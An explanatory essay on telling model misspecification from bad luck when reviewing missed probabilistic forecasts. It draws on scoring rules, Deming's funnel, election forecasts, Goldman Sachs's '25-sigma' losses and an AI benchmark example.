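# Separating model misspecification from bad luck in forecast post-mortems

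## What a probabilistic forecast says, and what counts as a miss

In a forecast post-mortem, the forecasters or someone else review how a forecast was made, once its outcome is known, and decide what to change in the next one. Central banks, election forecasters and people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) all hold post-mortems. Forecasts that missed by a wide margin are the hardest to review because the miss has two possible explanations. Either the method was flawed, which statisticians call model misspecification, or the method was sound and the outcome was one the forecaster had rightly called unlikely, which is bad luck. The two can look the same when the result arrives, but they call for opposite responses.

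### Distributions, medians and intervals

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event, called the forecaster's *predictive distribution*. A reader can use this distribution to judge whether an error of one point is ordinary or astonishing. A single number, such as "inflation will be 2%", is nearly always wrong by some amount and gives the reader no way to make that judgment. For a yes-or-no question, the distribution reduces to a single probability. On election night in 2016, according to the Harvard Gazette's *The puzzle in politics and polling* (2017), the statistician Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the US presidency at 71%, which left Donald Trump a little under 30%.

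A forecast of a quantity spreads probability over a range of values, and forecasters usually publish a summary. The outcome is as likely to fall above the *median* as below it. A 90% *interval* is a range that the forecaster believes has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, normally with a 5% chance on each side. Opinion polls have intervals too, though newspapers tend to print them as a margin. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, give the example of a poll that puts a candidate at 53% with a standard error of 2 points. People often read it as a 95% interval from 49% to 57%, which leaves a 5% chance that the true figure lies outside.

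So an interval has an expected miss rate. The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* explains how the Center draws the cone on American storm maps. The Center builds the cone from circles along the forecast track, each sized so that two-thirds of its own forecast errors over a five-year sample fall inside. It should therefore expect a storm's centre to end up outside its circle about one time in three.

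A forecaster can get the middle of the distribution right and still give the wrong odds if the width is wrong. In a simplified calculation for the 2020 US election, Gelman and colleagues take Joe Biden's expected share of the two-party vote to be 54%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of the error) of 2 points, and assume that he needs 51.7% to win under the state-by-state electoral system. His chance of winning is then 87.5%. If the standard deviation is 3 points and the expected share is still 54%, his chance drops to 77%.

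The tails of a predictive distribution are the unlikely values at either end, and a result that lands there is a *tail outcome*. A *miss* is an outcome to which the forecaster gave a low probability, such as one outside the 90% interval. People often use the term more loosely. Silver complained to the Harvard Gazette that in politics, people call a forecaster wrong whenever something with less than a 50% chance happens. By the stricter definition, FiveThirtyEight did not miss in November 2016, because it gave Trump a 30% chance and events with that probability happen often, but anyone who gave him 1% missed badly.

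### Calibration and the logarithmic score

*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016), published the day after Trump's victory, pointed out that someone who calls ten elections at 70% each should get about three wrong. A perfect record would suggest that the 70% was too low. Gelman and colleagues calculate that about five to nine correct calls out of ten would be consistent with calibration, so only gross failures show up quickly. Mark Otto and MinJae Lee give an example of such a failure in Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), where the two statisticians remind readers that "our 90% intervals were correct only about 25% of the time".

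A forecaster can also be calibrated but useless. For example, anyone who predicts that a test score will fall between 0% and 100% will never miss. The other quality statisticians look for is *sharpness*, which is how concentrated the predictive distribution is. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes the ideal as a predictive distribution identical to the true one that generates the outcomes. Nobody can observe the true distribution, so the working advice is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

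The *logarithmic score* rewards both qualities. It is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave the event 70% receives a penalty of 0.36, one who gave it 30% receives 1.20, and one who gave it 1% receives 4.61. For a quantity such as a vote share, the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome replaces the probability.

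Forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20, or about 0.61. Stating 90% raises it to about 0.76, because a 90% forecast is penalized much more heavily than a 70% forecast when the event doesn't happen. Stating 50% raises it to 0.69. Waghmare and Ziegel call a score *proper* if the expected penalty is lowest when forecasters state what they believe. Metaculus, a website where the public competes at forecasting, uses the logarithmic score for those competitions. But a bad score on one question is weak evidence of a bad forecaster, because someone whose 70% is exactly right will still receive the 1.20 penalty three times in ten.

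### A forecast of 50% and a result of 80%

Suppose a forecaster predicts the highest score any AI system will get on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) by the end of the year. The forecaster's median is 50%, and the 90% interval runs from 35% to 65%. The actual top score is 80%.

A score of 80% is a miss. The forecaster gave scores above 65% about a one in twenty chance, and the result is 30 points above the median, twice as far as the upper edge of the interval. The median and interval don't show the shape of the upper tail, so we can't tell from them how unlikely 80% was. The example is invented but plausible. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills.

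A forecast can miss because the method was flawed or because the forecaster was unlucky. The forecaster may have assumed a steady pace of improvement when the available evidence showed that the pace had already picked up. Or they may have considered all the available evidence and correctly given a jump to 80% a small chance, but it happened anyway.

Silver judged FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for the 2016 Republican nomination and the general election differently. The site had been sceptical that Trump could win the nomination, and Silver wrote, "We didn't just get unlucky," in a post that Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported. The early estimates of Trump's chances had not come from a statistical model. Silver later told the Harvard Gazette that he could not much blame anyone for doubting Trump in June 2015, but that by that November, after Trump had spent months at the centre of the race,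 he and others should have adjusted faster. The polls had been showing Trump ahead. Silver saw little to repair in the general election model, which he thought had given Trump a real chance and correctly identified Clinton's weakness in the electoral college.

The admission is easier to trust than the defence because it went against his interest. But he gave checkable reasons for both, about what FiveThirtyEight did with the information it had at the time. A single Trump victory could not have shown that 30% was the right probability.

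### Two opposite mistakes

Walter Shewhart, who pioneered statistical quality control in factories, described two mistakes people make about variation in manufacturing, and Shraim restates them in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*. The first is to react to ordinary random variation as though it had a special cause, which in forecasting means rebuilding a sound method after an unlucky draw. The second is to attribute a result to ordinary variation when it had a special cause, which means excusing a broken method as unlucky.

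The first mistake is called tampering, and it does measurable harm. W. Edwards Deming, who taught quality management, demonstrated it with a funnel. A marble dropped through the funnel lands a little way off its target by chance, and the operator decides whether to move the funnel. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, lists three rules for moving it in response to the last drop, and all three do worse than leaving it alone. The most natural rule is to move the funnel by the size of the last error in the opposite direction. Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, works through fifteen drops with the same chance errors under each rule. The marbles land up to 5 units from the target on either side when the funnel stays in place, but range from 10 units on one side to 7 on the other when the operator corrects it after every drop.

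The first drop has a chance error *e*₁ and the second has a chance error *e*₂. After the first drop the operator moves the funnel to −*e*₁, so the second marble lands at *e*₂ − *e*₁. If the errors are independent and equally large on average, the variance (the average squared error) doubles. A forecaster who responded to the 80% by adding 30 points to next year's median would be following the same rule.

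The demonstration assumes that the funnel was pointing at the target all along, which is what a forecaster has to find out. If someone had knocked it sideways, moving it back would have been right. A sound process can also be improved. In a classroom version that Shraim ran, students fired a catapult at a mark 80 inches away. Their shots scattered most when they adjusted after each one, and much less once they had reviewed the whole procedure, held the catapult still and launched it the same way every time.

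Professionals with a lot at stake tamper too. A study of more than 20,000 professional basketball games found that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to one of its authors in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. Yet teams that lose by one point and teams that win by one point have nearly identical records in the five games before and the five games after. Coaches were also slightly more likely to change the line-up when the opposing team had shot its free throws well, which they can hardly influence. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, the study itself, found that coaches revised more after a loss even when everyone had expected them to lose.

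Fewer experiments have examined the second mistake, but it may be more common among forecasters. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, which summarises advice from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner, warns that people more often learn too little from a failure than too much, and overlook flaws in their basic assumptions. It gives no count, so this is the judgement of experienced people rather than a measurement. In the benchmark example, if the forecaster's assumption about the pace of progress was wrong but the verdict is "unlucky", the same assumption goes into next year's forecast, which will probably be too low again.

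### Sound and flawed methods, good and bad results

Both mistakes start from a bad result. Otto and Lee lay out the full set of possibilities by crossing the quality of a decision with the way it turned out, and their scheme carries over to forecasts without much change:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound method** | Deserved win | Bad luck (a "bad beat", in poker slang) |
| **Flawed method** | Dumb luck | Just deserts |

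Most people judge a forecast by its result, because the result is what they can see. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) opens with an old complaint about this, a Latin epigram that John Owen published in 1607. In it, Ancus passes for wise because his bad plan happened to succeed, while the public thinks even Cato a fool when his careful preparations fail.

Otto and Lee think dumb luck is the most harmful of the four because forecasters are rewarded before anyone notices the flaw. Good Judgment explains that it can happen when two errors cancel. A forecaster might overrate both how fast AI systems are improving and how hard the benchmark is, predict 50%, and see a result of 50%. Nobody would see a reason to review the forecast. The following year, with an easier benchmark, only one of the errors would remain. Good Judgment therefore recommends post-mortems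 on successes as well.

Even people who were involved in a forecast can find it difficult to work out which row it belongs in. Otto and Lee describe a dry year in the management of American waterfowl. Ponds were low and ducks were few, but the official model surprisingly prescribed another generous hunting season. The technical team followed it, partly to keep regulators and hunters committed to the system, and learned afterwards that none of the regulators had used the full season the model allowed. Otto and Lee leave open whether the team's decision was sound or lucky, and ask whether the team should have understood the model's prescription better before deferring to it.

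A post-mortem has to settle on a row because its main purpose is to decide what to change in the next forecast. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is an example. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021, and Bank staff concluded that surprises in energy prices and other global factors could broadly account for that peak error. But those shocks could not fully explain why the Bank's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wage growth remained too low after 2022. The staff had already improved how their models treat energy, and they are now working on wages, prices and expectations. The forecaster who expected 50% and saw 80% has to decide whether next year's forecast needs a higher median, a wider interval, both, or no change in method.

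## Bad luck and misspecification defined

In conversation, "bad luck" can mean any surprise and "misspecified" any model that someone dislikes. A post-mortem needs tighter definitions.

### Misspecification

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, with some settings to be estimated from the data. A forecaster might assume that a benchmark's scores rise by the same amount every year, with bell-shaped scatter around the line. Each choice of slope, starting point and amount of scatter gives one member of the family. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) calls the model correctly specified if the process that produces the scores belongs to the family, and misspecified otherwise.

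More data won't cure this. Statisticians usually fit a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the settings that make the observed data most probable. If the truth lies outside the family, they end up with the closest member instead. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *g* and a model distribution *f*, it is

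D(*g*‖*f*) = the average of log *g*(X) − log *f*(X), over outcomes X drawn from *g*.

This is the extra logarithmic penalty that a forecaster incurs on average for stating *f* when the truth is *g*. In the earlier example, stating 90% when the chance was 70% raised the expected penalty from 0.61 to 0.76, so the divergence is about 0.15. Suppose that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve but the forecaster fits only straight lines. Ten more years of scores will bring the forecaster closer to the best straight line, but that line still eventually exceeds 100%.

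A model may also give the correct average while getting the rest of the distribution wrong, as Shalizi explains in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of a later book by White.

Many forecasters never write down a family of distributions, so the definition has to be looser for human judgement. Misspecification is then a flaw in the assumptions behind a forecast that makes its probabilities differ from those the available information supported. It also covers a modeller who picks the right family but gives it a wrong number. In practice, the assumptions can be hard to find. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) quotes an older paper on "the inability of the experts to identify clearly the empirical basis" of their intuitive opinions. If a forecaster can't say where a probability of 50% came from, a reviewer has little to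 inspect except the number.

### Bad luck depends on what the forecaster knew

In a common classroom demonstration, a teacher flips a coin, looks at it and covers it. The probability of heads is now 0 or 1 for the teacher, but it is still one half for the students. Neither is mistaken, because they have different *information sets*. Gneiting and Ranjan use this term for the data, expertise, theories and assumptions at hand.

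They call a forecast *ideal* relative to an information set if it equals the true distribution of the outcome given that information. Lerch and colleagues say, less formally, that an ideal forecast makes the best possible use of the information at hand. Bad luck is then an outcome in the tail of an ideal forecast.

An example from Gneiting and Ranjan shows how much depends on the information set. The outcome is the sum of a number μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise that also has variance 1. Suppose μ is 2 and the outcome is 3.

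| Forecaster | What they do | Predictive distribution | Chance they gave to 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Knows μ and uses it | Mean 2, variance 1 | 16% |
| Climatological | Knows only the long-run pattern | Mean 0, variance 2 | 1.7% |
| Sign-reversed | Knows μ but gets its sign wrong | Mean −2, variance 1 | About 1 in 3.5 million |

The climatological forecaster missed only through bad luck, because the forecast made full use of the little information available. The sign-reversed forecaster had as much information as the perfect one but misused it. *Luck* in this sense shrinks as knowledge grows. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that an ideal forecast based on more information gets a better expected score, unless the extra information leaves the forecast unchanged.

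A forecaster who reads nothing could blame every miss on luck, because the climatological forecast is ideal relative to no information about μ. For a post-mortem, the information set therefore has to include what the forecaster could reasonably have known. Reviewers will sometimes disagree about what is reasonable, for instance whether a forecaster should have noticed a result posted the week before.

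### Five kinds of flaw

The simplest flaw is a wrong input value. For example, a forecaster might use an old leaderboard and start from a top benchmark score of 35% when another laboratory has already published 45%. Even if the forecaster reasons very well about the pace of progress, the forecast will be about ten points too low.

A forecast can assume the wrong form of trend even when every input is right. Suppose the top score on a test went from 10% to 20% to 40% in successive years. A forecaster who repeats the last gain of 20 points expects 60% next year, and one who assumes another doubling expects 80%. Doubling fits the three scores better, but it can't continue for long because the maximum score is 100%.

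A forecaster may also omit a cause. Surveys tend to reach too many well-educated people, and many state polls in 2016 did not correct for this, which probably led them to understate Trump's support. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, found that 92% of 317 late state polls in 2020 adjusted for education. Yet the national polls that year had their largest error in 40 years, so education can't have been the only thing missing.

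A forecast can have a reasonable centre but too narrow an interval. A poll's printed margin covers only sampling error, which comes from interviewing a limited number of people. Errors from other sources, such as who agrees to answer, are on average about as large, according to *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting* (Gelman, 2021). If the two are independent, the total error is about 1.4 times the sampling error. The poll described earlier, with a candidate at 53%, should then have a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 59% instead of 49% to 57%.

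Finally, a forecaster can treat errors as independent when they are correlated. A trailing candidate who needs to win three states, with a 20% chance in each, has a 0.8% chance of winning all three if the states are independent and a 20% chance if they always go the same way. For The Economist's 2020 forecast, Gelman and Heidemanns simulated polling errors that were similar in states with similar voters.

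A forecast can also look bad because the recorded outcome is faulty, which is neither misspecification nor bad luck. In the 2020 US presidential election, officials counted many postal votes late, and the early returns favoured Trump more than the final count did. On 4 November, Gelman's post *Don't kid yourself. The polls messed up* (2020) compared a forecast of 356 electoral votes for Biden with an expected result of about 280. Biden finished with 306, so a third of the apparent error disappeared by the final count. A benchmark score can also mislead if the system saw the answers during training. Reviewers should check that the recorded outcome is right before they try to explain the error.

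### Gelman's case against the luck excuse

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, helped The Economist build its 2020 election forecast from state polls, national polls, and economic and political indicators. On the eve of the election, it gave Biden a 97% chance of winning. Its 95% intervals for Biden were 259 to 415 electoral votes and 51.5% to 57.3% of the vote. Biden won with about 52% of the vote. If the forecast for his vote share followed a bell curve, it gave a share that low or lower roughly a 5% chance. The day after the election, when Biden appeared to be heading for the low end of both intervals, Gelman considered but rejected the explanation that the forecast was fine and the team had just had bad luck.

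Gelman starts from the fact that the result fell near the edge of the forecast's 95% interval. Results do sometimes land there, but no forecaster expects a particular one to, so the result is a reason to question the model's assumptions. His argument depends mainly on the next premise, that errors have causes. An error term stands in for everything the modeller left out. If polls all over the country are wrong in the same direction, something other than chance made them wrong, such as Republicans refusing to answer surveys or turning out in greater numbers than expected. A better model might have included those causes or allowed more uncertainty for them. Gelman concluded that the team should ask how it could have anticipated the error, rather than stop at "bad luck".

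He saw four ways the team could have changed the model beforehand to bring its probabilities closer to 50%:

1. Widen the intervals, because polls can go wrong by more than they have in the past.
2. Shift the forecast towards the Republicans, on the theory that the polling errors of 2016 would recur.
3. Add information, such as new-voter registrations, which had favoured the Republicans in several swing states.
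4. Pull the forecast towards an even race, because few voters change sides in a polarised country.

Widening a forecast's uncertainty lowers the favourite's chance of winning less than one might think. A candidate who expects 52% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points, has an 84% chance of winning. Widening alone would lower that to 60% only if the standard deviation rose to 8 points, and the 95% interval would then run from 36% to 68%, which is far too wide for a modern presidential election. Anyone who thinks 84% is far too high must therefore also think 52% is too high, and needs a reason. Polarisation might be one, but Gelman wondered whether a forecaster who pulls every forecast towards an even race would have wanted to give Ronald Reagan only an 80% chance on the day before his 1984 landslide.

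Shifting a forecast to offset the last error runs into the problem of Deming's funnel. Polls overstated Republican support in 2012, according to Gelman's *Aiming your gatling guns in the wrong direction* (2025), so a forecaster who corrected for that would have done worse in 2016. The Economist's team didn't make such a shift in 2024. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) explains that they allowed for more polling error, reworked the economic part of the model and estimated the correlations between states more carefully. They assumed that pollsters were already trying to fix their biases, but the polls overestimated the Democrats again.

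The main reply to Gelman is that forecasters could not have known some of the causes. Clinton and colleagues, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, collected more than 2,800 polls and compared them with the certified results. They ruled out several popular explanations, including late deciders and Trump supporters who lied to interviewers. But they judged it impossible to identify the cause conclusively with the available data, because nobody knows how the people who didn't respond voted. Adjusting for party and past vote, which had worked in earlier elections, did not fully remove the error. The Economist's team could hardly have corrected in October for a cause that the task force couldn't identify after the election.

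Gelman's premise about error terms is true, but it doesn't rule out bad luck. A coin also lands heads for physical reasons, and someone who loses an even bet on it is still unlucky. A cause counts against the forecaster only if the forecaster could have learned of it, or at least of the risk of something like it. So the direction of the 2020 polling error may well have been bad luck.

The 97% is harder to excuse, because the team had reasons to doubt it before the vote. In *So what's with that claim that Biden has a 96% chance* (2020), published the day before the election, Gelman admitted that the team had kept bell-shaped tails by default and never designed them to make sense. He put the chance of something unique and unanticipated happening closer to 10% than to 1%, and thought that wider intervals and tails could lower Biden's chance to 90% or maybe 80%. Betting markets had been less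 confident than the poll-based forecasts for months, but they also gave Trump about a 3% chance of winning California, so copying them would have been unwise.

The team could have caught the problem in the summer. In July the model gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the most votes. This seemed too high, so they checked the model and found bugs and conceptual errors. Fixing these barely moved the expected vote but widened the uncertainty. But they had tested the model on 2008, 2012 and 2016, and had judged its win probabilities mainly by the two close races. They didn't simulate another few months of steady polls, which would have shown the probability rising back towards certainty.

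### "All models are wrong"

Someone could object that the distinction between misspecification and bad luck is empty, because if every model is misspecified, then every miss comes from a misspecified model and nobody is ever simply unlucky. The statistician George Box said that "all models are wrong, but some are useful", and specialists in misspecification mostly agree with the first half. In *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), Cosma Shalizi writes that there are very few situations where we should think our models are well specified. Gneiting and Ranjan concede that forecasts are hardly ever ideal in practice.

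This is correct under the strict definitions. But a post-mortem only needs to find flaws that the forecaster could have found at the time and that changed the probabilities enough to change somebody's decision. A miss without any such flaw can be recorded as bad luck, even if the model was imperfect.

Suppose a firm would have lost money if Trump had won in 2020, and it could buy insurance at 10 cents per dollar of loss. The insurance was overpriced if his chance was 3% but a bargain if it was 20%, so an error of that size matters. When Gelman replaced the bell curve with one that has much heavier tails, in a version of the forecast that already had wide intervals, Biden's chance fell by only 3 points, to 75%. Few people would act differently because of that. But a bookmaker might care about 3 points even if a newspaper reader doesn't, so whether a flaw matters depends on who is using the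 forecast.

*Misspecification in Statistical Models* describes an index by Bruce Lindsay and Liawei Liu that measures how easy a flaw is to find. It is essentially the number of observations needed to detect that a model is false. The forecaster described earlier had a median of 50% and a 90% interval from 35% to 65%. If that forecaster's medians are always 1 point too low, and the forecasts are bell curves of the right width, a standard test needs around 500 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. If the medians are 10 points too low, it needs about six. The 1-point bias is real misspecification, but no sensible reviewer would blame a miss on it. Forecasters can also find flaws without using outcomes, as The Economist's team did in July by reading their own code.

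### Three test cases

Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance that a coin will land heads five times in a row, and it does. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the forecast was flawed. If the coin is fair, 3% was right and the forecaster was unlucky. If the forecaster had watched someone buy the coin in a magic shop, 3% was probably too low and the method was flawed.

The definitions apply to good results too. The Economist's 95% intervals covered most of the state results in 2020, but Gelman and Morris, in *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, called this "a matter of luck". The state results were so strongly correlated that if Biden had done a bit worse, many of them would have fallen outside the intervals. FiveThirtyEight was also lucky. By Fortune's (2020) calculation, FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for 14 battleground states were off by an average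 of 4.1 points in 2020, compared with 3.4 in 2016, but it picked the wrong winner in only two of them, down from five. Fortune thought the public was more forgiving because Biden had won.

A miss can involve both a flaw and bad luck. The benchmark forecaster expected 50%, and the result was 80%. Suppose a careful reading of the evidence at the time would have supported a median of 60% and a 90% interval from 40% to 80%. Even that forecast would have given a result of 80% or more only a 5% chance, so there was bad luck. The actual forecast, assuming a bell curve, gave it about a 1 in 2,000 chance, and the flaw accounts for that hundredfold difference. Of the 30-point error, 10 points came from setting the median too low and 20 from luck. Correcting the flaw means raising the median by 10 points and widening the interval by 5 points on each side.

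## What a single miss can show

A reviewer cannot conclude that a forecast was wrong just because it gave the outcome a 1 in 2,000 chance. Far less probable things happen every day. There are 635,013,559,600 possible hands of 13 cards, so whatever hand a card player picks up had a chance of about 1 in 635 billion. Econlib's *Selective Coincidences* points out that this is thousands of times less likely than winning the Powerball lottery, yet players overlook it at every deal.

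### Rare events and surprising events

In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver separated rare events from surprising ones. A rare event has a small probability. A surprising event has a small probability compared with the other things that could have happened. Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, give the formula for his *surprise index*:

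surprise index = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / pᵢ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and pᵢ is the probability of the one that occurred. The numerator is the average probability of the outcome that occurs, so an index near 1 means nothing unusual happened. Every hand of cards has an index of exactly 1, because all hands are equally likely. A yes-or-no event with a 1% chance has an index of 98 if it happens.

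The same thing happens with forecasts of counts. Suppose a fire service expects 100 house fires next month and assumes that fires break out independently. *A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024) gives an approximation for the numerator of Weaver's formula for such counts, 1/(2√(πλ)), where λ is the expected count. With λ = 100, this is 0.028. No result is more likely than exactly 100 fires, yet it has only a 4% chance. Its index is 0.7, so it should not surprise anyone. A month with 130 fires has an index of about 49.

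In the running example, the forecaster had a median of 50% and a 90% interval from 35% to 65%, and the top score was 80%. If the forecast was a bell curve and we round scores to whole points, the index is about 160. So the result was surprising in Weaver's sense as well as rare, but this doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 1% chance happen one time in a hundred, and each time one does, the index is 98.

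The index can also fail to flag a suspicious event. A hand of thirteen spades has an index of 1, like any other hand, but the other players would suspect the dealer. The hand stands out partly because it is easy to describe. *Coincidences and the encounter problem* (2011) bases a measure of unexpectedness on the gap between how complex an event is to produce and how complex it is to describe. The hand also stands out because people can think of another way it might have happened. Suppose a cheat stacks one deal in a million and takes all the spades in a tenth of those. Then a hand of thirteen spades is about 63,500 times more likely to have come from the cheat than from a fair deal. An ordinary hand is just as improbable in a fair deal, but it raises no suspicion because a cheat has no particular reason to deal it.

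*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) states as a general principle that nobody can tell from a probability distribution alone whether an outcome came from it. To judge an outcome in the tail, a reviewer also needs some idea of how likely the distribution was to be the right one, compared with others.

### Bayes' rule applied to the 80% score

Bayes' rule says how far an outcome should move someone between two explanations. It is simplest in terms of odds:

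odds of a flaw after the outcome = odds of a flaw before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the outcome if the forecast was flawed, divided by its probability if the forecast was sound. If the two probabilities are equal, the outcome is no evidence either way, however improbable it was.

The forecaster who expected 50% may have overlooked signs that progress on the benchmark had sped up. Suppose that a rival forecast without this flaw would have centred on 75%, with the same spread. Before the result, the reviewer gives the flaw a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19.

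If the original forecast was a normal distribution (a bell curve), it assigned a probability of about 0.0005 to a score of 80% or more. The rival assigns about 0.29. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 580, which raises the odds that the forecast was flawed from 1:19 to about 31:1, a probability of about 97%.

But the forecaster never said that the distribution was normal. A *Student t* distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, and how heavy depends on its "degrees of freedom". With 3 degrees of freedom, a Student t curve can have the same median and 90% interval as the normal curve, but the chance of a result of 80% or more is about 0.009, eighteen times as high. The likelihood ratio is then only about 32, and the chance of a flaw is 63%.

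| Chance of the flaw before the result | After the result, if the forecast had normal tails | After the result, if it had Student t tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 25% |
| 5% | 97% | 63% |
| 20% | 99% | 89% |

A reviewer who started with a 1% chance of a flaw would therefore blame the method in one case and bad luck in the other, even though the two forecasts would have looked identical as written. If the reviewer starts at 5% and thinks both shapes were equally likely, the chance of a flaw after the miss is about 76%.

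A short record of a forecaster's past errors can't settle the shape of the tails. Suppose the forecaster has made 20 earlier forecasts and the largest error was 15 points. In *Evaluating Probabilities Without Model Risk*, del Castillo and Puig (2025) derive a limit that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. The chance of an error larger than some value is at most the largest error so far divided by the product of that value and the number of errors. For an error of more than 30 points, the limit is 15/(20 × 30), or 2.5%. They calculate that a limit like this holds at the largest observed value in about 63% of samples, and that tripling it, here to 7.5%, raises the figure to 95%. The normal curve gives an error of more than 30 points in either direction a chance of 0.1%, and the Student t curve gives it 1.8%. Both are within the limit, so the record is compatible with either curve.

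The result also depends on the rival forecast. The one centred on 75% was fairly bold. The more careful one described earlier, with a median of 60%, put only a 5% chance on a score of 80% or more. Against that rival, the initial 5% chance of a flaw rises to 84% if the original forecast had normal tails, but to only 22% if it had Student t tails.

These calculations are slightly inaccurate because they use the chance of a score of 80% or more, when the reviewer knows that the score was 80%. The stricter method compares the heights of the curves at 80%. With the rival centred on 75%, it changes the 97% to 91% and the 63% to 71%. The gap narrows, but the Student t case is still much less certain.

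### Goldman Sachs and the 25-sigma days

Sometimes a miss is so extreme that the prior hardly matters. In August 2007 a hedge fund run by the investment bank Goldman Sachs was down 27% since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Some commentators wrote that such an event should happen once in 100,000 years.

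In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often large losses should occur if daily losses follow a normal distribution. A loss of at least 2 sigma should occur on one trading day in 44, one of at least 4 sigma about once in 126 years, and a 7-sigma loss once in about 3 billion years. The chance of a 25-sigma loss on any given day is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸, or one such day in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. They compare this to winning the UK National Lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. They concede that Goldman might just have been unlucky, but ask whether investors would rather have their money with the incredibly unlucky or the incompetent.

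Taleb, a former option trader, makes the same point with Bayes' rule. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners defended themselves against the charge of incompetence by calling the loss a "10 sigma" event. Under a normal distribution, a loss of 10 sigma or more has a chance of 1 in 1.31 × 10²³. Taleb compares this with a Student t distribution of the same scale with 2 degrees of freedom, under which the chance is 1 in 203. After such a loss, someone who had been 99.9999% sure that losses were normally distributed should give that a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the loss was strong evidence that the partners' model was wrong.

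Both calculations rule out Goldman's normal distribution, but they don't show what should replace it. Dowd and colleagues dismiss the suggestion that real losses have fat tails (much heavier than normal ones), on the grounds that moving the probability's decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. But fat tails can move it much further than that. With Taleb's Student t curve, a loss of 25 units or more has a chance of about 1 in 1,250, or roughly one trading day in five years. Goldman could also have had the right shape and the wrong width. If the true standard deviation was ten times what the bank thought, its 25-sigma days were 2.5-sigma days, which should occur about once in 160 trading days.

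The model was wrong under both possibilities, so the bad-luck defence fails. Dowd and colleagues are right to reject that defence, but they are too quick to dismiss what is probably a large part of the explanation. The bank could have known about the risk by 2007, because the stock market had crashed in 1987 and Long-Term Capital Management had failed in 1998.

A large miss is more informative about tails than a long quiet period. Taleb's example is the Argentine stock market, which fell so far on 12 August 2019 that estimates of its tails had to change. Years of quiet days could not have shown that the tails were thin, since a fat-tailed market is also quiet most of the time. As a rule of thumb, he rejects the normal distribution after any event of more than 4 or 5 standard deviations. The 80% benchmark score was below that threshold, at 3.3 standard deviations from the median.

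### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

At the other end of the scale, one forecaster thinks an outcome is unlikely and another thinks it slightly less unlikely. In November 2021, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky compared forecasts of whether an AI system would reach the gold medal standard at any International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary school students, from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

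Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out in advance how much credit each result would earn. Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, meaning that the odds would shift towards him by a factor of two. If none did, Christiano would get an eighth of a bit, a shift of only 1.1 times, because the forecasts gave that result 92% and 84%.

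In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental systems had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Anyone who had found the two forecasts equally credible should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of two-thirds. Someone who had given Yudkowsky's forecast a 5% probability should raise it to just under 10%. If a rival forecaster had been certain of gold, the result would have shifted the odds against Christiano's forecast by a factor of 12.5, the maximum possible because no one can give an event more than a 100% chance. An event to which a forecaster gave probability *p* can shift the odds against that forecast by a factor of at most 1/*p*.

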